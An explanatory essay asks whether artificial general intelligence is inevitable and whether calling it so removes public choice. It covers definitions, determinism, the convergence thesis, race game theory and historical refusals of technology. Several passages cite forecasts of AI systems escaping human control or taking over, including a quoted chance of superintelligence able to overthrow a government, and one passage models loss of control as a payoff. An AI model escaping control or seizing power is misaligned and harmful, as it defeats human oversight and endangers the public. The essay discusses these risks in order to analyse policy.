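# Is AGI inevitable, and does saying so take away the public's choice?

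## What do people mean when they say AGI is inevitable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and some of its rivals have made AGI their stated goal. Many people inside and outside the industry believe AGI is inevitable, meaning that it will arrive no matter what anyone does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible." The journalist Garrison Lovely, who thinks AGI is not inevitable, quotes the remark in the newsletter Obsolete.

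Anyone who believes AGI is inevitable has little reason to argue, vote or organise over whether to build it. So it matters what people mean by "inevitable", and they mean rather different things.

### What counts as AGI, and how close it is

AI had come a long way by December 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it together with the company's model Claude (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). The proof ran to some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*).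 Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) lists these results alongside some much lower ones, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench.

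People disagree about whether this is AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or a test. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes Brockman describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

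Existing definitions of AGI measure different things. OpenAI's charter defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. François Chollet, whose work led to the ARC-AGI tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns skills on unfamiliar tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate scales, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while those early models were general but "barely articulate", as Musser puts it in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

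Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It passed only under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, and under the economic family the answer was unclear without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's ARC score might well change the result for skill acquisition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The paper also cites an older survey in which experts' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. Their median date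 for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two events sound nearly the same.

"AGI is inevitable" can be a truism or a very bold prediction, depending on how AGI is defined. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI already exists, so the claim is hardly a prediction. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, it means that AI will certainly come to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People can be tempted to defend the modest version and then draw conclusions that only the bold one supports.

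### Four claims under one word

Even with a fixed definition, the word "inevitable" covers at least four claims:

- AGI will exist at some point.
- It will come soon.
- It will have certain properties: general, autonomous, a substitute for workers and not just a tool for them.
- Its effects on society will follow, whatever people do.

A person can hold any one of these without the next. Ege Erdil's views on timing are an example. In October 2025, he and two colleagues called the full automation of human work inevitable in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Thirteen months later Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as a median date for it. He was speaking with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel,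 2026). Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

Two of the essay's three co-authors, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, have also disagreed about when AI would drive large economic growth. In an earlier conversation, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, whose writer says they had not heard the recording. If those figures are right, two people who would make the same claim about inevitability were decades apart on when a government should be prepared for that growth.

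The blog post *On Inevitability* (2026) proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Almost anything, including human extinction, will happen at some point in humanity's entire future, so calling AGI "inevitable" without a timeframe is not very informative. Someone can check the claim that "AGI is 5-inevitable". The post also points out that leaving out the number hides a bad inference, from "this will happen eventually" to "so we may as well build it today".

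The claim that AGI will have particular properties is separate from the claim that it will exist, although some definitions combine the two. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy and paid work in its definition of AGI, so anyone who accepts that AGI in this sense will exist has already accepted most of its form. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system could qualify by matching an educated adult on every test, yet still act only when asked, or work alongside employees without replacing them. Some researchers reject generality as a goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that the field should pursue specialised systems and judge them by how fast they adapt to new tasks.

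Believing that a technology will arrive does not commit someone to a particular view of its effects. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the essay by Barnett and colleagues, is by a writer who is a technological determinist by most people's standards and accepts that the mode of production shapes a society. Yet the reply points out that the essay offers no evidence for its claim that a highly automated world will be good by default. *Human agency at stake* grants that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what curtails human agency. US Senator Bernie Sanders also separates AI's arrival from its effects. In a video lecture of October 2025, he said that "everybody agrees" AI will transform the country, then proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to change how that transformation turns out. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, who discusses the lecture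 in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), calls this picture of AI deterministic. That description fits Sanders's view of AI's arrival but not his view of who gains and who loses from it.

The effects might even come without AGI. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* describes a forecast in which automation without general intelligence supplies food, energy and essential services at almost no cost. A public that argued only about whether AGI will exist could overlook this possibility.

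### Strong and weak inevitability

Josh Brake, in *The Best Resistance is a Demonstrated Alternative*, separates two kinds of inevitability. Under strong inevitability the present state of the world already determines the outcome, and all anyone can do is wait. Under weak inevitability the outcome is highly likely so long as the dominant forces in the current system stay in place. Brake, who teaches engineering and uses AI tools for hours most days, thinks that most claims of the strong kind are really the weak kind in disguise. (One of Brake's examples of strong reasoning is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That seems an odd choice, given the first word of the title.)

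Brake's distinction, which concerns what the outcome depends on, is easy to confuse with one about confidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides those who expect AI to transform society into "strong" believers, who think it certain, and "weak" ones, who think it only likely. Its example of a weak believer is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set two conditions, that present trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. A person may be 99% sure that AGI is coming because they are 99% sure that nobody will try to stop it. Despite that confidence, this is still weak inevitability in Brake's sense, because the outcome depends on whether people try to stop it.

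Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, asserted in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was bound to come, and Fisher and Severini count him among those who are certain. Ten years later he gave three mechanisms: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage, which would make people stop at nothing to be first. The third mechanism depends on how people behave, which laws, treaties and fear have sometimes changed. An inevitability that rests on that mechanism is therefore weak in Brake's sense, however certain Vinge was.

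One could reply that if nobody can shift the dominant forces, weak inevitability is as binding as the strong kind, and the distinction only offers comfort. Brake answers that the broader system has to change, and that people should build working alternatives as well as object. Whether they can do so on the scale that AI would require depends on politics and markets, not on how inevitability is defined.

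### A forecast is not a reason to give up

People also treat "this will probably happen" as if it meant "there is no point in trying to prevent it". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, does not draw that conclusion. In a November 2026 interview, he gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, but he also argued that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets against theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Kokotajlo likewise told Patel that humans will probably lose control within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies".

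Both forecasts give the chance of an outcome if things go on as they are. To conclude that effort is useless, someone would also need to know that the chance would be almost the same if people made a serious attempt to change the outcome. Christiano's 1 in 3 is not an estimate of that second chance, and Kokotajlo plainly thinks it is lower. Even if the two chances were equal, people could reasonably think the attempt worthwhile, because an attempt that fails to prevent AGI might still delay it by ten years or change who controls it.

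### Two views of technology

The debate over whether AGI is inevitable draws on an older dispute about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely fixes how society changes. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* summarizes this view as "if x, then y", meaning that doing one thing makes a particular outcome inevitable. Optimistic and pessimistic predictions can be equally deterministic. Few people hold the view in its pure form, but the milder version, that technology makes some kinds of society much more likely than others, is hard to deny.

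Social constructivism is the view that social groups, interests and institutions decide what form a technology takes and what it is for. Its adherents look for points where a design could have gone another way. Zachary observes that this view prevails among scholars of technology, while nearly every influential American who talks about AI in public sounds like a determinist. He also repeats a complaint that the political theorist Langdon Winner made about 25 years ago, that constructivist ideas help historians reconstruct past choices but are "distinctly impotent" for present matters. The complaint is fair, because proof that people once had a choice about some other machine does not show that anyone has one about AGI.

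Many writers fall between these two views. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects only "total" determinism and holds that people can speed up the technologies they prefer relative to the dangerous ones.

In January 2025, Fisher and Severini argued that the dispute over AI is mostly about history and only slightly about computers. They believe no scientific proof can settle whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, or whether technical progress will keep accelerating. The mathematics of 2026 has made the first question much less important in practice, since a machine that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is doing intellectual work whatever philosophers call it. The other two questions are still open, and people answer them largely from how they understand the past.

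### From "inevitable" to "no say"

Hardly anyone writes out the reasoning that leads from AGI's inevitability to the public's helplessness. Written out, it needs something like this:

1. AGI will be built whatever anyone does.
2. It will take one form: general, autonomous and able to replace workers.
3. That form settles what AGI does to society.
4. Nobody can change when it comes, or by what route, by enough to matter.
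5. People have a say over something only if their choice can make a difference to it.
6. Therefore citizens have no say over AGI.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but it needs every one of them, and the first four in the strong sense. If premise 1 says only that companies will build AGI as long as present incentives last, then citizens might have a say over those incentives, and the conclusion no longer follows. Some of the argument's natural allies also cast doubt on premise 4. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay full automation, and they argue that people should hasten it, which assumes that people have a choice.

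Refuting one premise, though, restores only part of the public's choice. If premise 4 alone is false, the public may influence only when AGI arrives and by what route. Even if the first four premises were all false, citizens could still have no say because a few companies and governments made every important decision. The existence of more than one possible future is therefore not enough to give citizens agency, which is the public's ability to know its options, choose among them and have the choice take effect.

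Believing that AGI is inevitable could also take away the public's choice, even if the belief is false. Fisher and Severini note that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first, which brings the transformation closer. Voters who hear often enough that AGI is inevitable may stop trying to influence it, and then they will have no influence over it.

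## How strong is the case that advanced AI will take the same form whatever people choose?

The fullest recent argument that advanced AI will take the same form whatever people choose is an October 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way, and argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it decides. They conclude that AI agents able to replace workers outright are certain to come, and that anyone hoping for tools that only assist workers is mistaken. Their historical evidence is stronger than some critics acknowledge, but it supports a much weaker claim than the one they make about AI.

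### Inventions that arrive twice

Barnett and colleagues picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, and their first evidence is that inventors often reach the same branch independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found that passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite produces aluminium, and smelters still use that process. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues think language models fit this pattern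 too. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

The economist Robert Heilbroner had made much the same case more cautiously in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought the steam mill had to follow the hand mill because technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". His evidence was simultaneous invention, the absence of technological leaps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and scientists' willingness to predict broad capabilities decades ahead.

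Heilbroner's explanation is more useful than his evidence. A society can build only what it understands, and its industry often lacks the skill to build even that. Hero of Alexandria made a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a steam engine that does useful work needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Accurate casting needs a metalworking industry, which needs specialised firms and capital that build up slowly. These constraints fix the order in which technologies can appear, but they do not force anyone to develop the next one. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop productive technology, and he warned that with this kind of reasoning it is easy to mistake what came earlier for the cause of what came later.

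Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor was indispensable. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had the process from Héroult in the same year. But simultaneous invention doesn't show what happens when a whole society decides against a technology, let alone every society. Hall and Héroult drew on the same chemistry, in economies with demand for cheap aluminium and under laws that let people sell it. Because those conditions were the same for both men, their case can't show what would have happened under different ones.

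It is also weak evidence about form. In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan: 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner used the count to show that inventions come in clusters rather than at random, but it also shows that one purpose can have many technical solutions. Balloons and aeroplanes both fly, yet a world with only balloons would be very different from ours. Similarly, there may well be more than one way to build a machine that does intellectual work.

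### The Aztecs had wheels

Hall and Héroult shared a scientific literature, so Barnett and colleagues also compare civilisations that had no contact, to rule out that kind of influence. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing apart from Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated and terraced farmland, street grids around central plazas, the concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem that societies face. They compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but have the same camera-like design.

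Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, a company that builds AI aligned to individual users, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but ran no carts on them. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. It is unclear, though, whether llamas pulling carts would have done better on mountain paths. Drago's other examples include Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years, and the large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas where nobody invented the bureaucratic state.

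The wheel is weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues than Drago thinks. They list it among the things that separate civilisations invented independently, and a wheeled toy is enough to make that true. But the example does refute their stronger claim that societies develop technologies in roughly the same way, because the same invention changes an economy when it is used on wagons and not when it is used on toys. Heilbroner gives a similar case, although he was arguing that technology develops in a fixed sequence. Manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts first in France and then independently in England, but the system did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

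The wagon, the submarine and the rest may all arrive in the end, but they can arrive very late. *Human agency at stake*, which defends the convergence thesis, mentions that Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620 and that nobody used such vessels in combat until almost two centuries later. It attributes the delay to missing science and industry, which seems right. But if people could choose a delay that long for AGI, the delay would matter to them far more than AGI's eventual arrival.

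### What competition selects

Isolated societies converge, when they do, because they face similar problems. Rivals in contact with each other also converge because whoever falls behind has to copy the leader or lose. This second reason is the stronger half of the determinist case. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed it in a 2015 article, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises his argument that economic and military competition constrain what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a time to make uncompetitive choices. A firm may refuse a cheaper process and a state may refuse a weapon, but if the firm then loses its customers and the state its territory, most of those left after a few rounds will be adopters, even if nobody wanted this result. *Gradual Disempowerment* also quotes a 2024 work by MacInnes and colleagues, who hold that under competition "what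 is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Dafoe's theory and constructivism can both be right, because they apply at different scales. A historian studying one design office for a year will find people making choices, while one studying a continent over a century is more likely to find selection.

Competition also varies in strength. Most states use technology that others invented, and Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders speed up its adoption when rivalry between states is intense, because they fear attack or coercion. If so, the pressure to adopt should fall when rivalry eases.

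Selection works in this way only if the technology gives its adopters an advantage that comes quickly enough to matter and that they can keep. The penalty for lagging must also be severe, and there must be no authority that could bind all the competitors. What wins depends on the rules in force, which people can sometimes change. For example, a factory that installs filters on its own may lose to dirtier rivals, but a law that makes every factory install them removes the disadvantage.

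Barnett and colleagues come close to stating the first of these conditions when they say that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They set aside nuclear energy because it has good substitutes, and they treat nuclear weapons as the true test. They also cite the Catholic monarchies that tried to license and censor the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and the US attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. In all three cases the authorities were trying to contain books, designs or software, which were easy to carry or send across a border. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an apparent counterexample, but they discount it because it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has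 been feasible for only about one generation.

Drago points out that this narrows the thesis. The essay's earlier claim was that technologies "emerge almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right, but now it is that only the decisive ones are inevitable. The narrower version is more believable, but it makes most of the earlier evidence irrelevant. The telephone and toy wheels show little about whether states can refuse a decisive military technology. For AI, the thesis now depends on whether one particular form gives its builder a quick, overwhelming and lasting advantage.

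### Would AI that replaces workers win?

Barnett and colleagues argue that advanced AI will take the same form whatever people choose, and they use cleaning as an example. Giving a human cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm improves cleaning, but a person still has to be in every room, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms. If robots can do the whole job, a manufacturer can make a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but they expect the same logic to apply to virtually every job.

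This is a strong argument about output. Whether replacement is also cheaper depends on wages, and Heilbroner noted that labour-saving machinery does not catch on easily where labour is abundant and cheap. Automation on this scale would make labour very abundant and very cheap. Barnett answered this objection in an earlier article, which Drago quotes. Wages can fall only so far before people can no longer live on them, and keeping an AI running would probably cost less than that. This meets the objection, since cheap labour might slow replacement without stopping it. Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years, yet the essay's verdict on full automation is that "we should be glad".

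The essay's example also favors its argument, because few people care much who cleaned a room. But a patient may want a doctor who can answer for a decision, and a law can require a human signature. In these cases, the person's involvement is part of what the buyer is paying for or what the law requires, so removing the person does not produce the same thing more cheaply.

Drago's own answer is that markets can favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. The individuals who want tools that keep them employed far outnumber the firms that want to replace staff, and more customers means faster feedback. Products also tend to get cheaper as makers sell more of them, which is how solar power became competitive. But Drago admits that people who have lost their jobs to automation make poor customers, so the incentive to build assistive AI is strongest now and could disappear. The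 argument relies on path dependence, meaning that early events favour or close off later options, so an early lead for replacement could also become permanent. Drago also relied on the clumsiness of the agents of 2025, and that part of the argument has held up badly. Drago acknowledges that neither side can guarantee its forecast.

Even if AI that replaces workers does win out, Heilbroner's work suggests that much about society would remain unsettled. He thought technology shapes society mainly through the workers and supervision it needs. The hand mill needed craftsmen who could work at home at irregular hours, while the steam mill needed factory operatives who kept to the machine's schedule. But the technology did not determine who owned the factory, since the Soviet Union had much the same technology as old-fashioned capitalism. Heilbroner called this view "soft determinism", a phrase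 he borrowed from William James. He said nobody could tell whether the computer would bring the latter-day capitalist or the commissar, only that it would bring the technician and the bureaucrat. AI that needs no workers would hardly shape society in this way. Who owns it and who lives off it would depend even more on law and politics, though workers would lack the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

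### One builder is enough

Determinists can argue that worker-replacing AI is likely because only one developer has to build it. Suppose 20 developers are able to build it and each independently has a 90% chance of abstaining. The chance that all 20 abstain is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one builds it is about 88%. With only five able developers, it would still be 41%. To get the risk below 10% with 20 developers, each would need about a 99.5% chance of abstaining, which would be hard to achieve through conscience alone.

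The calculation multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the developers decide independently. A law or agreement that covers all of them removes that independence. In the extreme case, there is a 90% chance that all 20 obey it and a 10% chance that all 20 ignore it. Each developer is still 90% likely to abstain, but the chance that anyone builds drops from 88% to 10%.

Real laws are sometimes broken and sometimes collapse. Suppose the law has an 80% chance of holding, and each developer abstains with a probability of 99.5% if it holds and 50% if it collapses. A given developer still abstains about 90% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.896). If the law holds, there is a nearly 10% chance that somebody breaks it, and if it collapses, somebody almost certainly builds. The total chance that somebody builds is therefore 0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 1, or about 28%. Most of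 that comes from the chance of collapse, so keeping the law in force matters more than preventing the rare violation while it holds.

The determinist's best reply is that the chance of someone building AGI grows over time. If those odds applied afresh every year, the chance would reach about 80% within five years. To answer this, a law would have to become more reliable each year, or the delay would have to be useful in itself.

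### People who race and people who have to

Each developer's choice also depends on what it expects the others to do. For example, two rival companies or states might each choose whether to hold back or race. The table gives one rival's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
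| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p is above two-thirds. Each side therefore does best to hold back if it expects restraint and to race if it expects a race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone.

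If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. Each side should then race even if it is certain that the other will hold back, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually mean when they call AI an arms race. The first version is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is better modelled as a trust dilemma, given how dangerous it would be.

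In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that AI is a true arms race, because the fact that people are trying to build it fast does not make speed their best selfish move. Grace compares them to champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines rival cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The payoffs above support her doubt. Two sides will race in the prisoner's dilemma, but they will also race in the trust dilemma if each expects the other to, so seeing them race does not show which game they are in. The difference matters because people use the race both to excuse the risks they impose on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Grace points out that both arguments require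 the incentives of a true arms race.

Winning the race alone may be worth less than nobody racing, and the usual reason given is that the winner might lose control of its AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, models this risk. If nobody building AI is worth zero, winning with an AI under control is worth 10, and losing control is worth −90, then a 5% chance of losing control makes racing alone worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. That is more than zero, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 15%, racing alone is worth −5, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The switch comes at 10% with these values, and would come at 50% if losing control were only as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

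There are two good objections. A reader commented under the post that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning far more than the model assumes, which pushes the switch upwards. The other objection is from Hunter Ash, whom the post quotes. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of retaliation deters attacks. Ash argues that building AGI is the same act as firing it, so whoever holds back has nothing to retaliate with.

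Ash's point implies that the table's 0 for holding back while the other side races should be much lower. If it is −10, the game is still a trust dilemma, because racing alone still scores lower than mutual restraint. But restraint is then the best choice only if the other side is more than 92% likely to hold back, up from 67%. The post is right that the fear of losing does not by itself create a prisoner's dilemma, and it acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part. But two rivals who each need to be 92% sure that the other will hold back will probably race anyway.

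Real rivals are also rarely level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of them ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. If both states consider losing control bad enough, both pause. If they are less concerned about it, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the model sometimes gives a trust dilemma and sometimes an outcome in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A pause is easier to sustain if the winner stands to gain less, or if the states doubt that superintelligence is possible, though progress in 2026 has reduced that doubt.

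Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They are hopeful because the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and they cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence. That evidence is indirect at best, because the model depends on the payoffs that heads of government perceive, which a YouGov poll does not measure.

Firms' expectations of each other could decide whether they race, even if the payoffs stay the same. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a paper called *Racing to Ruin*, in which two firms decide whether to stop. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. With high trust, each doubling of the odds that a firm is rational cuts the chance that two rational firms race forever to roughly a quarter. Talk of a race can reduce trust. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*,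 argued that American AI companies gave China a reason to join a race by calling AI a winner-takes-all contest with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that this story misrepresents China's AI priorities. If that is right, a false belief about a rival could be enough to start a race that neither side's interests required.

### How much of the determinist case survives

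Drago's most serious objection is that nothing could refute the thesis, because it judges whether a technology's advantage was decisive by whether the technology arrived. The essay's treatment of cloning suggests that the objection is fair. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by stating in advance how large an advantage makes a technology unstoppable and how many years to allow for its arrival, but the essay specifies neither. The competition theory behind the thesis is easier to test, because Milner and Solstad tie the adoption of technology to the level of rivalry between states, and researchers can measure the two separately.

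Drago's history also weakens the stream metaphor more than the theory of competition. The Aztecs could limit the wheel to toys because none of their neighbours had carts, whereas AI companies can see within days what a competitor has released. Drago is more persuasive on how modern AI began. Google published the research paper behind today's language models although keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI started as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago believes that choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer. That estimate is debatable, since another company might soon have done the same, but the technology's timing still depends partly on people's decisions.

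The case holds up only as a conditional claim. AI that replaces workers will probably be built and spread if it gives a large and quick advantage, if its builders can keep control of it, and if nobody can restrain all the competitors at once. The first condition looks likely to hold, the second is in serious doubt, and the third depends on politics. A builder who loses control of the AI gains nothing from winning the race, so the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

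The historian Alex Roland leaves room for politics by saying that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it, an image that *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) takes up. That is true, but it underrates how much pressure competitors can put on that decision. Heilbroner takes this pressure into account. He thought technological determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which market forces and science had set technical change loose while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

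## Have societies refused or redirected a technology this valuable?

Societies have refused or slowed many valuable technologies, sometimes for decades and despite large losses. In most cases, though, the technology was replaceable or its benefits would have come slowly, and neither may be true of advanced AI. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. About thirty countries considered building them and most decided not to, but nobody stopped the first few countries from building tens of thousands.

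### What people have left unbuilt

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including fracking, gene drives and human cloning. A less familiar example is the vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". However, penicillin is poor evidence about AI because it was delayed by neglect, which AI does not face.

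Matthijs Maas, who studies how law can govern new technology, gives a longer list of abandoned technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas thinks any such list is too short, because people forget weapons that were never built. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

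Societies sometimes abandon a technology because it works poorly or has little use. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor, which may be enough to explain it. Similarly, giving up a bomb too big for any sensible target sacrifices little.

The list also includes the Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, which determinists might dismiss as a premodern curiosity. In *No True Scotland*, Maas objects that ruling out every awkward case this way makes a theory impossible to refute. The objection is fair, but Japan was also unusually isolated, and if competition forces adoption, isolated countries should find restraint easier. The case is therefore compatible with a more careful determinism.

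Barnett and colleagues respond to lists like these by arguing that restraint works only when a technology has good substitutes, or when its advantage is small or slow to arrive.

### Nuclear power and the price of refusing it

Refusing nuclear power was expensive, although it has been cited as an easy case. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague at the research group AI Impacts. Italy banned nuclear power, and in the United States, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. Korzekwa estimates that such restraint has in some cases cost tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths. The group's table, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives a lower financial range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year,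 and dates the earliest restraint to 1964. These estimates are rough, but even the low ones amount to large losses that some countries have accepted for decades.

The refusal lasted partly because it made nuclear power worse. The cost of a new technology usually falls as people build more of it, roughly following a power law:

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units built so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast builders learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For example, if each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings cut it to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original level.

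Nuclear power followed a curve like this until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition raised the cost of each plant and reduced the number of plants and small-scale experiments from which engineers could learn. Because plants were expensive, countries built few of them, which kept the cost high. Korzekwa doubts that limits on the use of AI would slow its development as much, since a developer may be able to make a dangerous system in the laboratory while deploying very little.

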